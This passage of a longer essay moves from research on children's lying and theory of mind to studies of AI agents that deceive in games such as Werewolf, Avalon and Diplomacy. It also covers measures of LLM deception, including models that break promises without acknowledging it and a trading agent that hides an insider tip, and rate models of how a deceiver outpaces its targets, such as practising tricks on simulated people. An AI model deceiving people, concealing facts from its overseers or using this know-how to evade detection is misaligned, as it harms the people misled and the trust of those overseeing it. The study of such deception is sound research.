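Psychologists often study children's lies with the temptation-resistance task, which Yeter, Kooi and colleagues describe in *It takes one to know one*. An experimenter asks a child to guess what the next toy will be, tells the child not to peek, and leaves the room. Most children peek, and many deny it when the experimenter returns.

Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee divided the development of lying into three stages. From about age two, some children deny what they have done without intending to deceive. When they say "no", they may only mean that they wish they hadn't done it. Between three and four, children begin to deny it while trying to look honest, but they often give themselves away soon afterwards. Between six and eight, they begin to adapt their lies to what the listener thinks and get better at maintaining them.

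According to *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, parents report first lies at about two and a half, while most children can't pass the explicit false-belief task before four. The task may underestimate them because it relies on language. But a denial doesn't require much understanding, since a child who has noticed that "no" leads to less trouble than "yes" can use it as a fixed tactic.

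Understanding other minds can still help a child start lying. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested this with a hiding game. A child hid a sweet under one of two cups, and the experimenter asked where it was and looked where the child pointed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the experiment included 42 children who never lied at first. Some then had lessons about what people think and believe, while the others learned about physical objects. Jefferson Public Radio (2015) reports that the first group later lied in about six rounds out of ten, and the second in fewer than two. The effect lasted more than a month.

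This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, but the experimenter wasn't wary. She believed the child every time, so always pointing at the empty cup would have won all ten sweets. Children can also discover this trick by themselves. Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie* describes a study in which children played such a game for ten days. Most learned to deceive within a few sessions, and how quickly they learned was related to their theory of mind and self-control.

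If the experimenter had started to doubt the child and sometimes looked under the other cup, the child could still have won half the sweets by pointing at random. To win more, she would have had to predict when the experimenter would believe her. She might have done that by tallying the experimenter's past choices, so even a high score would not prove that she was tracking the experimenter's beliefs.

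Newer studies disagree about which part of theory of mind matters. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, tested 104 children three times at four-month intervals. Children with a better understanding of false beliefs lied more in the hiding game four months later, even after the researchers controlled for age, language, self-control and family background. Earlier lying didn't predict later understanding. But false-belief understanding and lying weren't significantly correlated at any single time, so the link is not very strong.

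Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 slightly younger children in much the same way. False-belief understanding did not predict later lying, but self-control did, as did understanding that people want different things and understanding that people know what they have seen. To lie, a three-year-old may only need to notice who has seen what, as the scrub jays seem to do.

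### Surviving the next question

When children deny peeking in the temptation-resistance task, the experimenter asks them what they think the toy is. Those under five often name it correctly, revealing that they peeked. Psychologists call this semantic leakage, meaning that a liar gives away information an honest speaker could not have.

To avoid this, a child must do more than keep her answers consistent with one another. "I didn't peek" and "it's a dinosaur" don't contradict each other. They give her away only because the experimenter knows that a child who hadn't peeked couldn't know it was a dinosaur. A deceiver can check each new answer against a record of its earlier ones, but to avoid semantic leakage in an unfamiliar situation, it also needs some idea of what the target thinks an honest speaker would know.

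Even a skilled liar becomes less likely to succeed with each further question. If a liar has an 80% chance of getting through each question, and the questions are independent, they have about a 33% chance of getting through five. Transit reviewers could expose many invented claims by asking a series of questions. Questions are less useful against the flattering average, because the system can answer them truthfully until someone asks about the outer stops.

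Talwar and Lee connect the two parts of the task with two levels of belief understanding. Research links the denial to first-order understanding, the ability to work out what somebody believes. It links avoiding leakage to second-order understanding, the ability to work out what one person thinks another believes. This makes sense because the child has to consider what the experimenter thinks the child knows.

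*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14. The overall correlation between theory of mind and lying was 0.23. It was strongest for maintaining a lie and weakest for lying without being prompted. This suggests that keeping up a lie under follow-up questions depends more on understanding other minds than telling the first lie does. Across all kinds of lying, however, first-order understanding had a stronger link with lying than second-order understanding did, so the analysis offers less support for the idea that second-order understanding is especially important.

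Children may also give themselves away because they lack self-control. A child might know what the experimenter will conclude and still blurt out the name of the toy. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021) combined 47 papers and found a correlation of 0.17 between lying and theory of mind, and 0.13 between lying and executive function, which includes holding back impulses and keeping several things in mind. Executive function was more strongly linked to maintaining lies than to telling them initially. Researchers therefore have to separate the two abilities before they can attribute how well a child maintains a lie to theory of mind.

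*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* goes further and says that successful lies require theory of mind, citing studies in which better liars scored higher on theory-of-mind tasks. A correlation can't establish this, as an example with two invented groups of 100 children shows.

| Group | Children | Maintain the lie | Give themselves away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
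| A | Understand beliefs | 20 | 60 |
| A | Don't understand beliefs | 0 | 20 |
| B | Understand beliefs | 31 | 19 |
| B | Don't understand beliefs | 19 | 31 |

No child in group A maintains a lie without understanding beliefs, as we would expect if understanding were necessary, but 19 children in group B do. Yet the correlations are almost the same, at 0.25 and 0.24. To find out which group real children resemble, researchers would have to look for children who fail belief tests but maintain a lie through follow-up questions, and then check that the tests hadn't underestimated them.

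A training experiment with older children comes closer to testing whether theory of mind helps to maintain a lie. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied polite lies in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*. They gave 66 children aged nine and ten a disappointing gift, such as a crumpled piece of paper, and all the children admitted they didn't like it. About half then spent four weekly sessions discussing what characters in stories thought and intended, while the others read about physical events.

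Two weeks later, the children received another bad gift. They scored one point for pretending to like it and a second for giving plausible answers to follow-up questions, such as what they liked about it. The trained children averaged 0.81 points and the others 0.21. After six months, the trained children had lost their advantage in both theory of mind and lying.

The result supports a causal link, but the score combines telling a lie with maintaining it, so we can't tell how much the training improved each. The stories may also have taught the children about lying itself. In one, a girl who wants a turn on a swing falsely tells her friend that his mother needs him at home.

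An experimenter could separate belief tracking from a learned habit of feigning ignorance by changing what a child who hadn't peeked could know. Suppose the hidden toy is a dog that sometimes barks. If the child and the experimenter both hear it bark, a child who has peeked can safely name the dog, but if it stays silent, she should pretend not to know. A child who has only learned to guess wrongly after denying that she peeked would guess wrongly in both cases.

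But a child could pass this test by learning that it is safe to name a toy that has made a noise. The experimenter could therefore keep the bark and change only whether she was in the room to hear it. If she was out of the room, a child who tracks what the experimenter knows should mention the bark when naming the dog, so that she doesn't wonder how the child knew.

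## Looking for belief tracking in AI agents that play games of deception

Researchers get few clean trials of what a child tracks, because she can meet a new situation for the first time only once. But they can restart an AI agent from the same point many times and change one fact each time, such as who heard a dog bark. They can also build the agent with or without a component that estimates beliefs. Much of this research uses games in which some players win by deceiving the others.

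### What the games demand

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers, some of whom have special powers. The werewolves know one another and kill somebody each night. The survivors talk during the day and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they are as numerous as the villagers.

In Avalon, players propose and vote on teams for up to five missions, and an evil player on a team can secretly make its mission fail. The good side wins after three successes, and the evil side wins after three failures. In the full version, a good player called Merlin knows who is evil, and an evil player called the Assassin can still win at the end by naming Merlin.

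Players in Avalon know that there are deceivers among them, so the targets are wary from the start and get new evidence every round. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) calls the game a much more demanding test than the short stories of the false-belief task, because players must keep revising their ideas about one another.

The games are an imperfect test of lasting deception, because a fixed trick may survive the few rounds of one game and then work again on new opponents. Most of the research is about working out players' roles, which villagers do to find the werewolves. A werewolf already knows who the werewolves are and needs to estimate whom the villagers suspect, and only that estimate is belief tracking in the sense of premise 5.

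### Programs that calculate beliefs

Serrino and colleagues built DeepRole to play five-player Avalon in 2019. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, describe it as a combination of game theory and learned estimates of how good a position is. Five players can hold the roles in 60 different ways, and the program keeps a probability for each. It works roughly as follows:

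1. After each public move, it raises the probability of the role assignments under which that move was likely and rules out any that have become impossible.
2. It looks ahead and repeatedly adjusts each role's strategy towards the moves that would have done better.
3. Where looking further would take too long, a neural network estimates each side's chances from the position and the probabilities.

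A simplified example shows how a deceiver can use these probabilities. Two of the five players are evil, so an observer first gives each player a 40% chance of being evil. Two players go on the first mission, and one sabotages it. The observer assumes that evil players always sabotage missions, and so concludes that exactly one of the two is evil. The estimate rises to 50% for each of them and falls to 33% for each of the other three. If the evil player lets the mission succeed instead, the observer clears both. The evil player can therefore weigh the value of a failed mission against the suspicion it would bring.

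DeepRole's probabilities describe what a careful observer of the public moves should believe, so for an evil player they come close to belief tracking, though they may not match what a particular opponent believes. DeepRole didn't talk, but in online games it did better than human players as both a teammate and an opponent.

Cicero, which Meta published in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. It chose its moves and messages in four steps:

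1. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations.
2. It searched for moves that would do well against those predictions without straying far from how people usually play.
3. It settled on the moves it planned to make and the moves it wanted from the person it was writing to.
4. A language model wrote messages to fit those moves, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or would weaken Cicero's position.

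Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero's average score was more than twice that of the human players. It also betrayed allies, but a broken promise doesn't prove that Cicero planned the betrayal, because a promise could match its plan when sent and become false when a later search found a better move. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless count some of these betrayals as premeditated. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that has an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance that objective, and chooses its output for that reason.

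Cicero modeled people by predicting what they would do, but it kept no separate record of what each person knew or suspected. DeepRole was designed so that its moves depended on its beliefs. Neither program shows that a deceiver needs a separate component for beliefs, because a rule that links the history of a game directly to moves could in principle produce the same play, as the tally did in the reputation example.

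### Language models without a belief component

A language model that plays these games usually gets only the rules, its secret role and a record of what it has seen. Keller and Eisenmann describe the game Hoodwinked, in which killers controlled by GPT-4 got away with their crimes more often than killers controlled by smaller models. They also describe a system that combined GPT-4 with a separately trained rule for choosing actions. When it played a werewolf, it won as often as people did.

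Developers can improve such agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results. In 2025 Sarkar and colleagues trained language models on a game based on *Among Us*, in which a crew has to find an impostor. They rewarded messages that changed other players' beliefs about who the impostor was, and this doubled win rates compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with the same game, also treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes.

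In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a small language model played every role in Werewolf against copies of itself. The trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves that survived to the end had posed as plausible villagers in about 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. Posing as a villager is useful, but it is also the most obvious tactic in the game, and a werewolf can use it every time without knowing whom anyone suspects.

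Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, tested deception more directly. They trained language models to play the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to get the others to vote for somebody else. The Minion chose an innocent target and earned a reward when the other players voted for that target. Training increased the share of votes cast for the target by 2% to 29%, depending on the language model.

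Rewarding agents only for winning worked poorly in most of the games that Zhang and colleagues tried. The clearest exception was the Assassin in Avalon, which learned to say very little and focus on naming Merlin. This is relevant to premise 5 because finding Merlin means working out which player knows who is evil. The Assassin could have done this by modelling what the others knew, or by learning that Merlin tends to vote against teams that include evil players.

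The highest win rates in the same research came from training a whole side together and rewarding it for identifying hidden roles and steering votes. The trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10% to 95% with nine players. But werewolves already know who the werewolves are, so the reward for identifying them suits the villagers better. These results may therefore be better evidence about catching deceivers than about deceiving.

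### How wary the opponents were

The opponents in those games were language models that did not learn as the trained side improved, so a high win rate against them can be misleading. In *SocialGym* (2026), werewolves controlled by GPT-5-mini won 89% of games against the other models in a tournament but only 37% when GPT-5-mini also controlled the villagers. The same model played the werewolves in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the opponents.

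Opponents trained to detect deceivers would make a harder test. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do this in five-player Avalon without special roles. The training data came from 225 games, annotated with players' tactics and written reasoning about what each player believed and wanted others to believe. The best detector named exactly the two evil players in 18 of 25 new games, compared with 18 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same small model without this training, given the same kind of prompt, did so in 12.

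The detectors did less well on 20 games between people. Different versions identified exactly the right pair in 20 to 47% of these games, while the untrained model did so in 20 or 40%, depending on the prompt. Language models wrote all the dialogue in the training games, and people may hesitate, change the subject or get angry in ways that those games lacked.

Saad and colleagues say that a deceiver models the target's beliefs, so a detector has to model how the deceiver is modelling the detector. In support, they cite a 2023 simulation by Ştefan Sarkadi in which deception drove artificial agents towards higher orders of theory of mind. A simulation can show that deeper reasoning wins against the strategies its designer included, but a simpler strategy that the designer left out might have done as well. The AVCORP experiment can't settle the question either. It defines deception as intentional,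 and its evil players never trained against the detectors, so we don't know how they would have adapted or what they would have needed to represent.

### Taking the beliefs away

A more informative experiment compares the same agents with and without a belief component, as Gao and colleagues did in nine-player Werewolf. A separate program used claims, votes and deaths to estimate the probability that each player held each role, and the researchers varied which side could see its estimates.

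| Who saw the estimates | Games | Villagers' side won | Werewolves won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Villagers' side only | 150 | 25.3% | 74.7% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 68.7% |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 61.0% |

The villagers' side won almost twice as often when everyone saw the estimates as when nobody did. The villagers gained more when only the werewolves saw the estimates than when only the villagers did, so the werewolves did worse with the extra information than without it. If the estimates had helped whoever saw them, the villagers should have gained most when only they saw them.

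Gao and colleagues don't claim to know why. When everyone saw the estimates, the agents' actions matched the top suggestion only about 21% of the time, though the estimates may have influenced the agents in less direct ways. Telling agents more firmly to follow the estimates did not help. The version without estimates kept a prompt designed around beliefs but with the belief content missing, which may have affected how the agents played.

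The prompts Zhang and colleagues gave the villagers had a clearer effect. With one small model, the villagers won 21% of games with no special instructions and 12% when the prompt told them to plan how to influence others. When it also told them to keep explicit beliefs about who was a werewolf, they won 34%. Persuasive villagers can do harm by accusing the wrong person, a risk that werewolves don't face.

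None of these experiments removed an estimate of what the villagers suspected, as a test of premise 5 would require. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) comes closer by adding a Jester, who wins by getting the others to vote him out. An agent that could track and steer suspicion should therefore draw more of it as a Jester than as a werewolf. With three language models, the other players suspected both roles about equally, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for villagers and the doctor.

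Each model also tended to deceive in the same way whatever its role, which *Triadic Werewolf* takes as a sign that it was not reasoning about its opponents' incentives. Another explanation is that the agents knew how suspicious they looked but couldn't do much about it. The models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, and stronger ones might vary their deception more by role.

### What listeners believe and what speakers admit

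Winning a vote is an indirect sign that somebody believed a lie. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to estimate what the listener believed about each relevant fact before and after the conversation, and compared those estimates with the truth. Their score is the change in total error divided by the number of messages from the speaker. It correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive 60 conversations were, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

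The score depends on which facts go into the total. Suppose the average wait is short but the outer stops have long waits, and the transit reviewers care about both facts. They start out 50% sure of each. After reading the design, they are 95% sure that the average wait is short but only 20% sure that the outer stops have long waits. Their error falls by 0.45 on the first fact and rises by 0.30 on the second, so their total error falls by 0.15 even though the design has misled them about the outer stops. The office would notice this only if it scored each fact separately.

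The listeners in this research had no reason to suspect deception, so the results apply better to a first encounter than to a long relationship. The score also doesn't show how the speaker chose its words. Abdulhai and colleagues used it as a penalty in training and cut misleading dialogue by 77.6% compared with a standard model. If someone reversed the penalty to reward a model for misleading people, training would use an estimate of the listener's beliefs, but the finished model might have learned only which phrases tend to mislead.

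Another approach is to look for signs of deception in a model's own explanations. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine language models public promises to take particular actions, then let them choose their actual actions in private. The models broke these promises in 56.6% of scenarios. A tenth model, GPT-5.1, read their explanations for 20,428 broken promises. In 54% of cases, the model that broke the promise never acknowledged departing from its announcement. In 30% it did so in neutral terms, and in 16% it wrote openly of breaking a promise or reasoned about strategy. The share without acknowledgement ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano.

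These games give only limited evidence that most of this deception involved no thought about other people. Each game had only one round, so the models faced no later reactions. Shi and colleagues had also written the promises themselves, and many of the broken ones did no harm. In one game, for example, three people share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish. A model that has announced two fish, when the others have announced four each, saves the lake by catching one. The models also explained their choices only briefly, and may have left out calculations that affected them.

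Explanations can also describe something that never happened. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two language models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only that they had done so. The conversation up to that point was identical in every run, so a model could not have made a different choice each time. Yet when Shkolnikov later asked what it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead named a secret choice, the models recalled it with about 99.9% probability.

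The same problem affects research that asks players what they believed. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) questioned players only after each Werewolf game ended, so that the questions couldn't influence play. But a question may still produce a belief that played no part in the game.

### Showing that a belief causes the deception

Shkolnikov also ran the most direct test of whether the recipient's knowledge matters. In his story, an automated trading system called Alpha acts on a secret tip, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. He told each model either that Amy already knows about the tip or that she knows only what Alpha reports. He measured how strongly the model favoured the false answer before it answered. This matters because language models choose their words partly at random, and in another of his tests they sometimes gave a false answer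 while favouring the true one.

The preference for hiding the tip was stronger when Amy didn't already know it, by 33 percentage points in one model and 13 in the other. Nothing else in the story made hiding it more profitable. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 and 25 points with a positive wording, and only 8 and 1 with a negative one.

This is good evidence that information about what a recipient knows can change whether a language model deceives her. It isn't yet evidence of belief tracking in the full sense, because the prompt stated what Amy knew. A model could have learned from many stories that people confess to someone who has already found out. A stronger demonstration would take several steps:

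1. Find a pattern of activity inside the model that differs according to whether Amy knows, and check that it is the same whether she read a letter, overheard a call or heard it from a colleague.
2. Change that pattern while leaving the prompt alone, and see whether the model becomes more or less willing to hide the tip.
3. Make the same change for a person who will never read the report, which should have no effect on what the model tells Amy.
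4. Check whether other behaviour changes too, such as which documents the model shows her.

If the model hid the tip just as often after the second step, the pattern would be a by-product of reading the story rather than a cause of the deception.

The test also needs an unfamiliar situation. The training data of language models probably includes many Werewolf games and guides, so a model that bluffs cleverly may be repeating a bluff from that data. Shkolnikov found that a goal and a motive didn't make up for the lack of a tactic, since telling the models how to mislead Amy raised their preference for concealment by a further 48 and 24 points. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, say that a valid test must involve differences in knowledge that learned sequences of behaviour can't explain. They also warn that a model may understand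 characters in a story without using that understanding when it deals with someone directly.

Researchers could test for belief tracking by adding an unfamiliar rule to Werewolf. Each night, a bell rings in one villager's house, and anyone at home to hear it learns the name of a werewolf. Researchers could save a game just before the discussion and replay it with the bell in Ana's house or Ben's, and with that villager at home or away. If the agent playing the werewolf tracks what villagers know, it should try to discredit Ana only if the bell rang in her house while she was there. If it merely associates the bell with danger, it would accuse her even if she was out when the bell rang in her house.

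About 100 replays of each version would usually be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in how often the werewolf accuses her, whereas the peephole experiment had nine ravens. But replays of one saved game show only how the agent behaves at that point in that game. The researchers would need to repeat the test from many games. They would also need a new rule once the agents had trained on the bell.

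## Comparing how fast deceiver and target adapt

A deceiver that doesn't track its target's beliefs may be able to compensate by finding new tricks quickly. For example, a werewolf that can't tell whom the villagers suspect may still win if it finds new tricks faster than the villagers see through the old ones.

### A simple rate model

Let *T* be the exploit lifetime and *R* the time a deceiver needs to find its next trick. If the search continues while the current trick still works, the deceiver misleads the target for a fraction *T*/*R* of the time, or all of the time if *T* is larger than *R*.

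Suppose each trick works for 30 days, and the deceiver searches for new tricks while the current one still works. A deceiver that takes 60 days to find each new trick misleads the target half the time. One that takes three days always has another trick ready, because it finds ten in the time it uses up one. If the deceiver starts searching only after a trick has failed, it misleads the target for *T*/(*T* + *R*) of the time, where *T* is how long a trick works and *R* is how long it takes to find the next one. The slow deceiver then misleads the target a third of the time, and the fast one 91% of the time.

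In the model, seeing through one trick doesn't help the target with the next. If it does help, the deceiver gains much less from speed. For example, if the first trick lasts 30 days and each new one lasts half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds 60 days, however fast the deceiver finds new tricks. If each trick lasts 90% as long as the last, the limit is 300 days. A judge should therefore check whether the target generalises from one trick to the next before considering the deceiver's speed.

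### What a failed attempt costs

The model also treats searching as free, but a deceiver that tries out tricks on a real target may get caught. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the target notices a failed attempt 5% of the time. Each attempt then has three possible results: success (2%), a failure that the target notices (0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9%), and a failure that nobody notices, after which the deceiver tries again. The chance of success before discovery is

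0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29.

Lasting deception takes several successes, and the risk accumulates.

| Chance that the target notices a failure | Chance of finding one new trick before discovery | Chance of finding three in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 95% | 87% |
| 5% | 29% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% | Under 0.01% |

The deceiver could avoid this risk by practising on a simulated target. The simulation needn't be very good. Suppose 90% of the tricks that would work on the real target also work in the simulation, as do 5% of those that wouldn't. Then about 27% of the tricks that work in the simulation will work on the real target, compared with 2% of untested ones, and the deceiver's chance of succeeding before being discovered rises from 29% to 88%.

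But a simulation that predicts which tricks will fool people is a model of people. A system without one has to practise on real people, so fast iteration can replace tracking only where failures do the deceiver little harm or go unnoticed. Both conditions are common. Phishers lose little when a recipient deletes an email, and cuckoo finches have kept changing their eggs although hosts throw most of them out. Failure also does engineers little harm if the transit office lets them resubmit rejected designs without limit, which in the earlier example gave the city a bad design 31% of the time. A limit of three submissions would cut that to about 12%, but the office would then have no design 63% of the time.

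Researchers already test persuasion on simulated people. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), language models try to influence "clients" who each have a detailed profile, and another model scores the conversations. Persuaders that could see a client's full profile did significantly better. But personalisation hardly affected real people in the British experiments on political persuasion, so a deceiver that practised on simulated clients might learn to rely on tailoring that does little outside the simulation. The tasks were different, though, and nobody has directly compared the two sets of results.

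### Why one side may evolve faster

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Dawkins and Krebs suggested that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They called this the life-dinner principle, after Aesop's fable in which a hunter runs for a meal and its prey runs for its life. Slow rabbits leave fewer descendants than slow foxes do, because a fox that loses a chase can hunt again but a rabbit that loses dies. Rabbits should therefore evolve faster.

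Dawkins later described an effect that works the other way, the rare-enemy principle. If foxes are rare, most rabbits never meet one, and a slow rabbit does nearly as well as a fast one. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both principles into one model. Each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time and succeeds in a share *p* of them, and *b* measures how sharply missed meals raise its risk of death. If predators and prey die of other causes at the same rate, selection is stronger on the prey when

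*b* < (*ap*)² × (number of predators / number of prey).

When *a* = 1, *p* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1 and the death rate from other causes is 1, selection is twice as strong on the prey if predators and prey are equally numerous. With ten prey for every predator, which is more realistic, selection is 3.5 times as strong on the predator. In a second model, in which both sides evolve their running speed, McLean and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks often settles at a stable value between 0 and 1.

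Species that depend on deception to survive have the advantage of being a rare enemy. *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* describes this advantage in parasitoids, insects whose young feed on a host and kill it. Every parasitoid has to overcome a host's defences, but many hosts never meet a parasitoid. The same is true of cuckoos and their hosts.

The comparison applies loosely to people, with effort in place of selection. A victim may lose far more from a fraud than the fraudster loses from a failed attempt, which should make the victim learn faster. But the fraudster practices every day, while the victim may meet one serious attempt in ten years. A bank's fraud team faces large losses and gets daily practice, so it should adapt much faster than the bank's customers. Transit reviewers who see one design a year are more like the customers, since they get little practice.

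### How quickly people learn to distrust an AI

Experiments in which an AI model repeatedly misleads the same person give a rough idea of *T*. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a model from 2024) or a person paid to persuade, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

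On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a person's. The rate at which they followed Claude then fell by about one point per question, while the rate for human persuaders stayed the same. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where the rate fell by 1.58 points per question. The pattern was similar for DeepSeek v3, another language model.

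We can use these figures to estimate an exploit lifetime. Quiz takers followed Claude's wrong advice 46% of the time on average. If the decline was linear, the rate fell from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. People who took the quiz alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time, so the harm from Claude's advice would have fallen from about 23 points to 9. At that pace it would disappear by about the sixteenth question, though the quiz was too short to show whether the decline would continue.

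The quiz takers may have learned that Claude was unreliable, since their trust fell sharply after it argued against a correct answer they remained confident in. They may also have tired of its style, since both language models used more repetitive rhetoric than people did. Boredom alone would not easily explain why true advice lost so little influence, but people followed it 89% of the time and perhaps needed no persuading.

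People learn much faster when they get feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, a model from 2025. For some students, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Among those who saw the correct answer after every conversation, the share of disagreements that the model won fell from 56% in the first to 35% in the fourth. Among those who never saw the correct answers, the share did not decline systematically. These figures are noisy, because only about 18 students disagreed with the model in each round.

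A larger experiment assigned the feedback at random. In the fifth conversation, the model tried to talk each student out of a correct answer. On average, students were 95% sure of these answers.

| Model's advice in the first four conversations | Students who gave up their correct answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

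Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times did not do significantly worse than one that had been right four times (38% against 48%). *T* may therefore be very long for a target that never finds out, as the evidence on everyday lies also suggests. Even with feedback, the model still succeeded 21% of the time after four exposed errors. The rate was only 6% when it could state an answer but not argue for it, so conversation helped it overcome a bad record.

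The students were also poor at telling mistakes from deliberate deception. In the first experiment, those whose adviser was always wrong rated it about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. Someone who suspects a mistake might trust the adviser again on another subject, while someone who suspects a lie would not.

All these conversations took place within a short time. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected data in *Talk2AI* that could show whether the decline also happens over weeks. Their 770 Italian participants each had one conversation a week with the same model for four weeks and reported any change of opinion after each one. But 2,644 people had registered, and those who lost patience with the AI may have been the most likely to drop out, which would hide some of the decline.

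A false belief can also fade without the target learning anything. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In their later comparison of AI with elite debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again. Fading limits how long one conversation misleads someone, but the same arguments might work just as well the next time.

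### Pooling warnings

A deceiver can also practise on one target and use what it learns on another, which will not know about the earlier failures unless the two targets communicate. In the earlier example, twenty cities that did not tell each other about their problems all fell for the same trick. Suppose instead that the misleading design reaches one new city each month, and that the first city discovers the flaw after three months and immediately warns the others. Only three cities then approve the design. But if it reaches all twenty in the same month, they all approve it before the warning arrives.

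Cybersecurity agencies try to speed up such warnings by collecting reports from many organisations. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an alert, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, based on incidents across several sectors. The NCSC named six of the AI attack tools involved, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). An organisation that has never encountered these tools can prepare for them, although the NCSC warned that particular tools come and go.

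A warning that is too general may achieve little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI model tried to steer people towards sponsored products. The share who chose one was 5.7 points lower, at 55.5%, when those products were labelled and people were warned that the model would promote some of them, but the difference was not significant. Lessons after simulated phishing emails had a similarly small effect. In both cases, people knew someone might try to influence them, but they still had to work out which message to resist.

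### Faster attacks without new tricks

The NCSC's alert described a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin reports that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools worked faster and more cheaply than people, searched exhaustively and learned from failures immediately. Their activity was also easy to detect ("noisy"), though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

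Most of these attacks involve searching computer systems for flaws instead of deceiving people, so they are better evidence about fast search than about human vigilance. They show that a large increase in speed can make old tricks more dangerous, because attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

Speed matters when the attacker can act before the target responds. Suppose the first failed attempt sets off an alarm, but nobody reads it for a day. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker that makes one attempt a day has a 2% chance of succeeding in that time, while one that makes 100 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. So fast iteration can also work when the target sees every failure but reacts slowly. Speed alone does not change the 29% in the earlier calculation, which depends only on how often attempts succeed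 and how often the target notices failures.

The finding that the attacks contained nothing new may soon be out of date. In December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which attributes the change to progress in the most advanced AI models. It discusses what AI can do, whereas the November alert covered attacks that organisations had reported.

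### When targets use AI too

Targets can also use AI to learn faster, which shortens *T*. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, a trick that lasted 30 days lasts 3, and the deceiver finds the next one in 6 days instead of 60. The deceiver still misleads the target half the time, so AI's effect depends on which side it speeds up more.

Software companies have gained a good deal from AI. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says AI helps people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. Developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Fixing a flaw stops every attack that depends on it, but only on computers whose owners install the update.

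Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, expects attackers to gain more from AI in the short term, and Martin (2026) reports two of his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, while a defender's AI often can't tell whether it has prevented anything. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a mistaken defence can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step. Live search works because of the same two conditions, clear feedback and failures that do little harm, and they favour the attacker even if both sides have the same AI.

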